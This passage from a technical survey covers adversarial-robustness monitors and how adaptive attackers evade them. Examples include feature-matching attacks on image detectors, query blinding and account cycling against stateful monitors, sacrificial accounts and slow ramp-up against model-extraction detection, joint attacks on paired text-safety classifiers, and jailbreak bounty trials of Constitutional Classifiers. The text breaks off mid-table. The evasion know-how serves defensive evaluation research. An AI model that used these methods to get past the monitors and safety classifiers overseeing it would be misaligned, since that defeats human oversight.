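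Another monitor, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how the classifier's scores change. Images from standard attacks react to noise either more or less than normal images do. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of a genuine photo from a different class. The classifier then mislabeled the image, which also reacted to noise much as a genuine photo would. Accuracy fell to 17%, and to 0% when the attack also averaged over the noise. This technique, called feature matching, needs no λ because a single target covers both the wrong label and the normal reaction to noise.

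Hu and colleagues built a monitor with two tests that seemed impossible to pass together. An image had to keep its label when the monitor added noise, and it had to lie close to a boundary between labels. They attacked the monitor by optimising a weighted sum of four losses. For each image, Tramèr and colleagues instead made a version that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original by binary search until it passed both tests. Accuracy fell below 1%, and the monitor caught none of the altered images.

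Choosing a better λ would not fix these failures. An attack can reach the lowest possible value of its loss function and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, and more computation will not help.

Sometimes the loss is fine but the attack stops too soon. The original evaluation of one ensemble ran attacks for ten small steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different attack then succeeded on the remaining images. A reader of the original paper could have spotted the problem from the number of steps, if the paper reported it.

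Tramèr and colleagues observe that, for any particular attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so they did not offer their attacks as a standard set for others to run.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where the defence changes the gradient so that it no longer points towards adversarial examples, even though they still exist. Gradient masking may be accidental or deliberate.

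One of the thirteen defences deliberately made its gradients hard to use. In each layer, it set all but the k largest activations to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which activations are largest and so change the output abruptly, which makes the gradient at one point a poor guide to the output nearby. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the input at each step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50% to 0.16%, lower than that of the same adversarially trained classifier without the defence.

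Monitors can mask gradients too. The neighbouring-pixel monitor rounds the differences between pixels and counts how often each value occurs. A very small change to a pixel usually alters none of the counts, so the gradient is almost always zero. Bryniarski and colleagues had to replace the counting with a smooth approximation before they could attack the monitor.

Some results indicate masking, or at least that something has gone wrong. If the alterations are unlimited, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the rifle photo with a real picture of a chair. One of the thirteen papers described a monitor for speech recognition, and its designers' attack sometimes failed even without a limit. Tramèr and colleagues were therefore confident that the attack contained an error. After they corrected the error, the attack succeeded every time, with a median distortion of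 46, compared with 41 on an undefended system.

Another paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier has to give all the grey images one label, so with ten equally common labels it cannot be right more than 10% of the time.

A success rate that falls as the budget grows is suspicious for a similar reason. Any image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the best attack should succeed at least as often.

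### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

Signs like these catch only bad failures. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues propose a more active check, the binarisation test, which runs the attack on a system where an adversarial example certainly exists. For a classifier without a monitor, it works as follows:

1. Take a test image x and the budget ε. Draw random altered copies of x well inside the budget, and others exactly at its edge.
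2. Keep the whole classifier except its last layer, and record the activations that these copies produce.
3. Train a new last layer that gives x and the inner copies one label and the edge copies the other, without a single error.
4. Run the designers' attack on this new classifier, starting from x.

Each edge copy is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds none was too weak. Its failure against the original defence is then little evidence that the defence is robust. The test score is the share of test images for which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If the random search does nearly as well, the test was too easy to show whether the attack is strong.

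A monitor requires two versions of the test. The regular version uses edge copies that the monitor does not flag. However, the monitor may flag very little in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted version therefore uses edge copies that the monitor does flag and reverses the monitor's output, so the attack has to search for images that the monitor would normally reject. A competent joint attack should pass both versions.

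Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, several of which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken. Eleven of the original evaluations failed. Three of the defences were monitors, which they tested at a 5% false-positive rate. Nobody had yet published a re-test of one of these monitors, by Yang and colleagues. Its designers had reported 99% robust accuracy, but their attack scored only 0.26 on the regular version of the test and 0.63 on the inverted version, because it targeted only the classifier and not the monitor. A new attack based on feature matching scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy to below 12%.

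The test can also expose ordinary programming mistakes. One attack on a classifier without a monitor scored 0.04 on it. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. They fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, and the defence's accuracy dropped from 60% to 1% or less.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because flawed evaluations can pass, as two did. In one, the attack worked properly, but the designers had given it the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so it corrected the classifier's mistakes on some images. The test could not reveal this because its artificial classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

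Setting the test's difficulty is partly a matter of judgement, because even a good attack may miss the planted examples if the new last layer leaves too little room around them. All thirteen defences were weaker than claimed, so the study cannot show whether an honest evaluation of a defence that works would pass the test. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken their targets. One of these was Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot. Its failure suggests that a better attack exists, but it does not cast doubt on the break, since anyone can check the evading images.

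### Monitors trained against joint attacks

Designers have responded by including joint attacks in their monitors' training. The results below come only from the monitors' own designers, as the honeypot's 2% did before its re-test.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, keep the classifier fixed and train only the monitor. For each batch of images, they run the orthogonal attack against the classifier and the current monitor, mix the resulting images with benign ones, and train the monitor to separate them. They then run the next batch's attack against the updated monitor. They tried six network designs on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on 50 classes from ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps per attack.

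Before this training, the monitors detected ordinary attacks on the classifier almost perfectly but failed against joint ones, whose average SR@5 was between 84% and 99%, depending on the dataset and the attack. Afterwards it was between 0% and 2%. The classifiers' accuracy on clean images did not change because they were not retrained.

There are reasons to doubt this result. Lapid and colleagues tested the monitors against the orthogonal attack used in training and a close relative, the selective attack. Attacks also generally became less successful as the budget grew, with SR@5 as high as 17% in some tests at other budgets. An attacker allowed 16/255 can always make smaller changes, so the near-zero rates at that budget probably understate how often the attacker could succeed. The monitors may have learned to recognise large alterations.

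Lapid and colleagues also show that the attack's loss stops falling after a few steps and stays far higher than it did before training. A search that had got stuck would show the same pattern, so it is weak evidence for the robustness they infer. Their step size of 0.03 is nearly half the budget of 16/255, which leaves little room for fine adjustment. If the CIFAR-10 results were worst-case rates, Tramèr's theorem would also imply that a classifier with about 86% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists, but the best one in his 2022 comparison reached 79% at half that distance.

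In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copy the classifier and train the copy, called a verifier, to recover the true label of images that fool the original. When the original labels a photo "permitted", the system rejects the photo if the verifier gives that label too low a probability. The training images come from a joint attack, which tries both to fool the original classifier and to imitate the activations of genuine images in the target class.

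The evaluation included joint attacks on three image datasets, with a budget of 8/255 and 80 steps. At a false-positive rate of a little over 5%, between 51% and 57.5% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. At least 96% of attempts fooled the classifier, so the joint evasion rate across all attempts is nearly as high. Four simpler monitors, each tested against an attack designed for it, let through between 97% and 100%.

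The verifier therefore helps, but it still misses more than half of the attacks. Three ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same figures, which is somewhat reassuring, but all of them relied on gradients. Switching to ℓ2 alterations made more difference. With a budget of 3.0, about 95% of the attack images got through on two of the datasets and 38% on the third.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the design with parts removed. Without training on joint attacks, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. In a separate comparison, removing the imitation of genuine activations lowered the bypass rate from about 57% to 51%, but it also made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

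### Recent monitors tested only against unaware attackers

Not every designer in 2026 ran a joint attack. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and two co-authors, 2026) turns each run of a classifier into a graph of its active units and their connections, and trains a second network to recognise the graphs that attacks produce. When trained on examples of the same kind of attack, this monitor caught 89% to 99% of attack images on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate. The test used 200 benign images for each attack, so a 1% rate means that the monitor wrongly flagged two of them.

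Ben Hmida and Khan acknowledge that their attacks targeted only the classifier, and they call an attack on the monitor a crucial next step. Their "white-box" and "black-box" attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the classifier, but in both cases the attacker is unaware of the monitor. The budget was also very large, at up to 0.3, or about 76/255. A larger budget helps an attacker who also has to evade a monitor, but an attacker who is unaware of the monitor may use it to make changes that are easier to notice.

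Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) also report no joint attack in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. Their monitor uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to compare each image with ten descriptions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It then combines the ten similarities into one score. They call the method completely black-box because the monitor needs no access to the classifier, but the term doesn't describe what an attacker knows.

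They tested seven standard attacks on the classifier, with a budget of 8/255 for those that take one. The monitor's AUC ranged from about 63% to 99.8%, and they give no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The monitor did worst on two attacks that make small changes, mostly along the edges of objects, where they look less like noise. An attacker who didn't know the monitor existed could therefore still do fairly well against it by choosing one of these attacks. An attacker who did know could go further by computing the monitor's gradient and using it in a joint attack, because CLIP's parameters are public and the monitor's score is a smooth function of CLIP's output.

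## Experiments on monitors that track queries over time

The monitors in the experiments so far judge one input at a time, and the attackers who beat them could usually compute gradients. An attacker who sees only the marketplace's verdicts has to upload photos repeatedly to find one that evades detection, and a stateful monitor can examine those uploads together.

### Why a search by query leaves a trail

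If the attacker uploads a slightly altered version of his rifle photo and the marketplace rejects it, he learns almost nothing, because it would have rejected the original too. Many attacks therefore start with a photo that the classifier permits, such as one of a chair. The attacker blends it with the rifle photo until the verdict changes. Near that point, even tiny changes to the image can change the verdict. He tries many random ones, uses the verdicts to estimate how to make the image more like the rifle photo while keeping it permitted, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats the process.

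The attacker's test photos must be close together because his gradient estimate holds only near the current photo, and he needs many of them because he learns little from each verdict. One common attack, NES (natural evolution strategies), uses 200 queries for a single gradient estimate at its default settings.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor that detects near-copies among an account's queries. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns each uploaded image into 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike, even if one has been rotated or brightened. The monitor stores these numbers for each account. When a new image arrives, the monitor finds the 50 most similar images in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor flags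 the query, and the operator closes the account and clears its history.

### One attack, 288 accounts

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on CIFAR-10 with the boundary attack, which works much like the chair-and-rifle search. An account's first 50 uploads are safe because the monitor needs 50 stored images for a comparison. The 51st is a near-copy of the others, so the attacker loses the account, opens another, and continues from the last image. The attack takes 14,720 queries on average. Dividing that by 51 gives a little over 288, which matches the 288 detections that Chen and colleagues report. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) notes that this design can raise at most one detection in every 51 queries, so the monitor caught the attack almost as often as it could.

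The attack still succeeded every time, but with the monitor in place it needed about 288 accounts to produce one adversarial image. That might deter an attacker if each account requires a new phone number or credit card.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if these arrived in random order. Because the operator closes an account after one flag, a seller with 1,000 honest uploads would have a 63% chance of losing the account if each upload carried an independent 0.1% risk. A short history contains fewer images that a new upload could match by chance, but a seller who photographs one chair from sixty angles uploads many more near-copies than a random stream would contain. They accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

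An attacker who knows about the monitor can disguise each image before sending it, for example by changing its brightness. The attacker hopes that the classifier will give the image the same label while the monitor treats it as a different picture. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding. They also trained a neural network to produce disguised images that were far apart in pixel distance but kept their labels. The last column below gives the average number of queries per detection.

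| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES with brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES with learned disguises | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Local surrogate, untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The brightness changes did not hide the attack from the monitor, which still raised a detection every 51 queries. Detections fell from 6,377 to 264 because the attacker also used fewer queries for each gradient estimate. Only the learned disguises and the surrogate attack got more queries past the monitor between detections, and both failed more often than the unmodified attacks.

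When Chen and colleagues replaced the encoder with plain pixel distance, detections of the learned disguises fell from 97 to 12, because the attacker had trained the disguises to be far apart in pixels. The researchers suggest that training against a surrogate encoder might improve the attack, but they did not test this. No attacker in their experiments had the encoder's parameters, so their results cover only unaware and limited-knowledge attackers.

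### What the monitor remembers

An attacker may also know how much query history the monitor keeps. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker with a single account who can tell when his next query would trigger a detection, and stops just before it. If the monitor deletes images after 100 hours, he can wait until his earlier ones are gone. With the learned disguises he has to do this 97 times, which takes 9,700 hours, or about 13 months. If the monitor instead keeps each account's last 10,000 images, waiting doesn't help, but he can push out the old images by sending 10,000 unrelated ones each time. This takes about 970,000 queries in total, which would have cost around $1,500 at a commercial image service's prices at the time. Without the monitor, the paper's best attack would have cost about $20.

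The usual tiers of attacker knowledge do not distinguish these cases. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the encoder could still wait in vain for old queries to expire, because the monitor doesn't delete queries based on age. Another could have found the deletion period in the privacy policy without knowing anything about the encoder.

When the operator closes an account, this can also give the attacker information, because he learns that his last image was too similar to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that a careful attacker could learn roughly 5.6 bits about the encoder from each closed account, so he would probably need thousands of accounts to learn much. The operator can slow him down further by delaying closures, but this lets him make some extra queries before he loses each account.

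### Blacklight and a shared memory

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that the attacker can get any number of accounts. Their monitor compares each query with queries from all accounts, and it rejects every query it flags instead of closing the account that sent it.

Blacklight reduces each image to a fingerprint to make such a large search fast. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which contains 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. Blacklight puts each run through a one-way hash and keeps the 50 highest results. The hash is a function that turns a run into a random-looking number and is impractical to reverse. Blacklight flags an image if more than 25 of its 50 results match the fingerprint of an earlier image. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, so a near-copy usually keeps most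 of the original's fingerprint. The hash includes a secret random value, the salt, which the operator replaces whenever the database is cleared.

Li and colleagues tested the monitor Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. They report the attack detection rate, which is the share of attacks in which the monitor flags at least one query before the attack succeeds, and query coverage, which is the share of an attack's queries that it flags. Blacklight detected every attack. Its coverage was between 95% and 100% for four of the attacks and between 62% and 95% for the boundary attack. It usually flagged a query within the first seven, but the boundary attack made 19 to 48 queries before one was flagged.

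When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This was partly due to the query limit, because in 7 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, fewer than half of the attacks would have finished within it even without a monitor.

They also ran the monitor by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10. It detected the attacks too, but flagged less than 2% of their queries, because it can flag at most one query in 51 however good its similarity encoder is. When it rejected flagged queries without closing accounts, between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. The design therefore depends on closing accounts and offers little protection if accounts are free.

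Li and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about Blacklight. "Skilled" attackers knew that it was in use but not its settings, and "oracle" attackers knew everything except the salt. The skilled attackers added noise to their queries or shifted, rotated and zoomed them. Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded, in the sense that it flagged at least one query in each. The results for disguised queries do not include how many Blacklight would still have rejected, which is the important figure for a monitor that works by rejecting queries.

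One oracle attacker stopped at every rejection and resumed after the next database reset. The fastest attack needed 1,092 resets on average, which would take three years if the operator cleared the database daily, or about 45 days if the operator cleared it hourly to save storage. Another oracle attacker altered each image just enough to stay at the limit of 25 matches, and used up the whole perturbation budget after 533 queries. The two attacks he was trying to disguise had median lengths of 760 and 957 queries, both less than twice that number.

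*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes an attack that uses its first queries to infer properties of the monitor and then shapes its later ones to avoid rejection. This raised success rates against recent stateful monitors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. The attack is adaptive in both senses, since Feng designed it for this kind of monitor and it reacts to responses. Blacklight's immediate rejections probably make such an attack easier, because the attacker can see which queries matched.

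### The unequal cost of queries

Most papers on query attacks count all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that a marketplace seller can upload hundreds of chairs without trouble, whereas a few photos labelled "prohibited" may cost him his account. They call a query flagged if the classifier itself labels it as bad, with or without a separate monitor, and define the cost of an attack as

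cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. By this measure, existing attacks were expensive. The most economical one that they tested on ImageNet, RayS, needed only 328 queries, but 244 of those were flagged. The boundary attack had 3,843 flagged out of 4,555.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by sending more harmless ones. Suppose he has a line of 1,000 blends running from the chair to the rifle and wants to find where the verdict changes. A binary search tests the middle blend, discards half of the line and repeats. This takes about 10 queries, and on average half are flagged. He could instead start at the chair and move one blend at a time, stopping at the first flag. A compromise is to take large steps until a query is flagged, then go back one large step and continue in small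 ones. The last column is calculated from the cost formula, using the maximum number of queries for each of the two slower searches.

| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cheapest when c_flagged is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about 10 | about 5 | below 18 times c₀ |
| Large steps, then small | up to 63 | 2 | 18 to 937 times c₀ |
| One blend at a time | up to 1,000 | 1 | above 937 times c₀ |

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks along these lines. Their version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but two to three times as many queries in total. The tradeoff was much worse for attacks measured by ℓ2 distance. The version with the fewest flagged queries reduced them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries.

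They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images. Half of the attacks reached an ℓ∞ distance of 32/255 or less after 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original RayS. Changes of that size are noticeable. The attack normally relies on changing colour values by less than 1/255, but the detector accepts only ordinary image files, which cannot record such small changes.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) calls this work a promising first step but argues that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert defenders. That is true if the defender can link the queries to each other. A defender would easily notice 79 prohibited uploads from one account, but 79 accounts with one each might look like 79 careless sellers. The formula also omits a drawback of sending more harmless queries. The extra blends are near-copies of each other, so they should make the attack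 easier for a monitor like Blacklight to detect, even if the classifier flags fewer queries.

### Campaigns spread over many accounts

Accounts matter even more when the attacker does not need near-copies. In model extraction, or distillation, he collects a model's answers to many different prompts and trains his own model on them. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic of distillation run through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The paper examines what a provider can tell from the prompts alone if it cannot link accounts by payment or network data.

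Khilar used real conversations with ChatGPT and treated each internet address as an account. He inserted a campaign of 50 accounts into each test week. Together they sent about 1,640 prompts, mostly from a published set of mathematics problems, and each of the 50 sent about as many prompts as a typical user.

The basic monitor summarises the topics that each account asks about and compares them with the previous four weeks' traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction. It scores the group with what Khilar calls a two-scale statistic, which is high if the group's prompts cluster around a broad topic without being near-duplicates. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of those from past weeks.

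Monitors that evaluated each account separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns. The two-scale monitor caught between 79% and 93% in repeated runs, with false alarms in 0.7% of windows. A method that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 caught 60% in the same test and gave false alarms 11.6% of the time.

These rates come from small populations, where the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the monitored users. When the accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and properly calibrated. The alarm also responds to any coordinated change of topic. Honest groups that ran a standard mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts set it off about 80% of the time.

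Honest coordination limits what any monitor of this kind can detect. Suppose a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like the campaign in a share π of weeks. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can then detect the campaign at most α/π of the time, because it flags the ordinary group at the same rate. With α at 1% and π at 5%, the limit is 20%. The hardest case may be a relay, which passes on real customers' requests. Khilar cites one that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day.

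Attackers without customers gained less from their queries when they hid. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. At 3,000 prompts, an undisguised campaign raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4. The difference is a rough estimate of the effect of hiding, because the experiment used one small model, two training runs for each campaign and 400 test questions.

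### An alarm that misses most of the accounts

An attacker who knew the two-scale statistic could order his prompts to keep the score low. He estimated the score from his own sample of ordinary prompts, without testing anything on the monitor. Ordering the prompts this way reduced weekly detection from 0.80 to 0.31.

Another attacker accepted detection but controlled which accounts the monitor flagged. He assigned the most distinctive 30% of his prompts to five accounts he was willing to lose. The monitor still detected the campaign in 92% of the tests, but the group it flagged contained none of the other 45 accounts.

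The two results are compatible because the monitor weights each account by how much it contributes to the shared shift in topics, then flags the smallest group of accounts that holds half the total weight. Suppose the five sacrificial accounts hold 60% of the weight and the other 45 share the remaining 40%. The five alone hold more than half, so the monitor flags none of the others. It is right that a campaign is under way, but closing the flagged accounts removes only a tenth of the attacker's accounts. Even without this trick, the flagged group usually contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, although nearly all the accounts in it belonged to the campaign. A detection rate for a distributed attack therefore needs to be reported with the share of the attacker's accounts that the monitor identifies.

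To counter this, Khilar gave every account the same overall size before comparing them, so that only the direction of its shift in topics counts. He developed this version, hollowed selection, on the same 24 weeks as the attacks, then froze it and tested it on 17 later weeks. It caught every undisguised campaign. Sacrificial accounts no longer shielded the others, and it flagged 49% to 59% of the accounts they were meant to protect. It also caught 50% to 57% of campaigns that mixed their prompts half and half with natural ones, while the two-scale monitor caught none of these.

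### Contaminated calibration

Both versions performed poorly against attackers who started slowly. They set their baseline from recent weeks, so a campaign already running during those weeks becomes part of it. Khilar increased a campaign's volume steadily over the eight calibration weeks. Once the campaign reached full volume, the two-scale monitor's detection rate was 0.12, compared with 0.95 when the same campaign started at full volume. On the later 17 weeks, a similar gradual increase reduced hollowed selection's detection rate from 0.98 to 0.32.

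A longer history does not reduce the problem. With 300 past windows and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold lies near the third-highest score, so three or four windows that contain the campaign are enough to set it, whatever the other windows look like.

This attacker has to know or guess that the threshold is set from recent weeks, and roughly how many, and he has to be patient enough to start small. He doesn't need the formula for the score. The attacker who knew the two-scale statistic was still caught 31% of the time. The figures come from separate experiments with different baselines, but they show why a threat model should list knowledge of the calibration period separately. A "full-knowledge" test in which the campaign appears all at once would miss the more damaging attack.

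The operator could stop updating the standard for normal traffic, but ordinary traffic changes too. Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks, and those thresholds gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. Keeping only the reference traffic fixed raised detection of the slow campaign from 0.12 to 0.44, with false alarms at 5.2%.

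## Experiments on text-safety classifiers and guarded language models

An attacker can change a pixel's colour by a tiny amount but can change text only by whole words or parts of words, so gradients are less reliable for choosing the next change to text. It is also harder to measure how far the altered text is from the original, because two requests with almost no words in common can mean the same thing. Evaluators therefore judge attacks on text by their results, such as whether a harmful prompt got past the classifier or how much useful information the attacker obtained.

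### A second classifier as the monitor

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested one kind of monitor against several attackers. The attacked classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, that scores prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and blocks those at 0.5 or above. The monitor is a second safety classifier that scores the same prompt and raises an alarm if the two scores differ too much. Leong set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the score gaps on clean inputs, for a false-positive rate of about 5%.

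The first attacker did not know about the monitor but had DeBERTa's parameters, and searched for 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that would lower a harmful prompt's score. Of 100 prompts, 49 ended with scores below 0.5, although two of them had started there. Llama Guard 3, a larger safety classifier used as the monitor, flagged 37 of the 49, so the joint evasion rate, the share of attempts that got past both components, was at most 12%. A different monitor caught 46 of the 49. Using both monitors caught 48, but the combined false-positive rate could be as high as 10%.

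As a control, Leong added 20 random tokens to the same prompts, and the monitor flagged only 6 of the 49. It was therefore not simply detecting gibberish. Random text presumably leaves the first score high, so the two classifiers still agree.

Llama Guard may have given some of the 12 prompts that escaped it a low score from the start, rather than as a result of the attack. In a separate test, none of 50 attack texts that had worked on DeBERTa changed Llama Guard's classification from unsafe to safe.

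Leong detected only 1 of 50 harmful prompts with the same idea when pairing two commercial language models. However, the models generally agreed that these prompts were harmful, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, and the first model would have blocked most of them anyway.

### Attacking both classifiers

For the full-knowledge tests, Leong used copies of a larger DeBERTa model saved at different stages of the same training run. One copy served as the classifier and another as the monitor. The attacker had the parameters of both and used the weighted joint objective with equal weights. After the attack, 11 of 20 prompts scored below 0.5 on both copies.

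Five of those 11 prompts scored below 0.5 on the classifier before the attack, so they already got past it. Of the 13 prompts that both copies initially scored as unsafe, the attack succeeded on 6 (46%).

This test also used a different success criterion from the first. A prompt that scored 0.05 on one copy and 0.45 on the other counted as a success, even though the gap of 0.4 might have set off the disagreement alarm, so the true joint evasion rate could be lower than 46%. It could also be higher, because the search used an incorrect gradient for the second copy, and Leong acknowledges that a properly built attack might do better.

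The experiments did not include a joint attack on DeBERTa and Llama Guard, the pair that produced the 37 detections. The 46% comes from two copies from one training run, which may be easier to fool together than two unrelated models, so it does not show how many of those detections would survive a joint attack.

### The stall condition

Another attacker with the same parameters tried to keep the two scores close together. If s is the classifier's score and c the monitor's, his search minimises

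s + λ(c − s)²

The first term rewards him for fooling the classifier, and the second penalises disagreement. Suppose that c stays fixed whatever he changes. The derivative with respect to s is then

1 − 2λ(c − s)

and it is zero when the gap c − s equals 1/(2λ). While the gap is smaller than this, lowering s reduces the total. Once it is larger, the penalty grows faster than s falls, so lowering s further increases the total. The search therefore stalls at a gap of 1/(2λ), provided that the corresponding s lies between 0 and 1.

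At λ = 2 the gap is 0.25. If c is 1, the search stops at s = 0.75, where the classifier still blocks the prompt. The total is 1 at the starting point s = 1, 0.875 at s = 0.75 and 1.12 at s = 0.4, so a version that fools the classifier has a worse total than the original prompt.

This is an inconsistent loss of the kind that Tramèr and colleagues found in attacks on image monitors. A λ below 1 would move the stopping point below 0.5, but the gap would then exceed 0.5 and could set off the alarm. No choice of λ solves the attacker's problem while c stays at 1, so the attacker must also lower c, which the joint attack often did.

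In the experiment at λ = 2, 14 of 20 prompts stayed blocked. Nine of the 14 ended with s between 0.745 and 0.758 and c close to 1, as the formula predicts. When Leong tried 20 new prompts on the same pair of copies, 10 stayed blocked. With a second pair, only 3 of 10 stayed blocked, again with gaps close to 0.25. The formula therefore predicts fairly well where a blocked search stops, but not how often searches are blocked.

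The derivation also simplifies how the search worked. The search proposed changes using the classifier's gradient alone and used the combined loss only to choose among them.

The penalty on disagreement made the attacker less successful. With the penalty, 14 of 20 prompts (70%) stayed blocked, compared with 9 of 20 without it, although some prompts in both tests had started below the threshold. An attacker with both methods could use whichever worked, so the 70% is a poor measure of the monitor's robustness. The results also come from a single author, small samples and one penalised objective with a fixed λ.

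### The first trial of Constitutional Classifiers

Guarded language models are larger systems of the same general kind. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers monitor the prompts and answers. An attacker succeeds only if the model gives a useful answer and no classifier stops it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two monitors that Anthropic trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through. The monitors are meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field, in this trial chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks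 because a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 were active. They could query the system and had a description of its architecture but not its parameters, which made them limited-knowledge attackers with query access. Each tried to get answers to ten set questions, for up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as an average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the trial, participants could submit a second version after learning which answers had passed.

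Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none contained more than five answers with the full detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participant obtained only six answers at that standard across all their reports combined.

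The half-detail standard probably overstated some successes. A language model scored the answers, and Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best reports had exploited the scoring method, for example with very long answers. They judged many of these answers less useful than their scores indicated.

The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is close to the 50% setting that Bryniarski and colleagues treated as an extreme upper bound. The trial therefore shows that these participants failed to find a universal jailbreak for a system too strict to use.

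Anthropic then trained a more practical version to block chemical-weapons questions. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. In automated tests, it refused more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without the monitors. Some of these attacks were designed for guarded systems, but they came from a prepared set and could not adapt to the new monitors' answers. The 183 people had attacked the earlier version, so their failure and the small increase in refusals of ordinary conversations were measured on different systems.

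Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of prompts from the human trial to see what each component contributed. Even a model with no safety training answered only 16% of them in enough detail, apparently because participants had changed their questions so much to avoid the monitors that they often no longer asked for what they needed. Safety training lowered the figure to 14%, adding the prompt monitor lowered it to 2%, and using both monitors lowered it to 0.5%. The comparison reused existing prompts, so it does not show what the same people would have achieved against each version.

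### Trials at a usable refusal rate

Anthropic later ran bounty trials at refusal rates low enough for ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The first was the researchers' own version of the earlier design, with separate monitors for prompts and answers. Its answer monitor had no access to the prompt, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the prompt. The second used one monitor that read both the prompt and the answer.

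The third system saved compute by screening all traffic with a lightweight monitor and passing about 10% to a stronger one. The fourth, intended for production, replaced the lightweight monitor with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the language model's internal activations. This system passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger monitor and combined that monitor's score with the probe's.

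Participants could query each system and had eight questions to answer. The largest reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the trial. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it yields answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Methods that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
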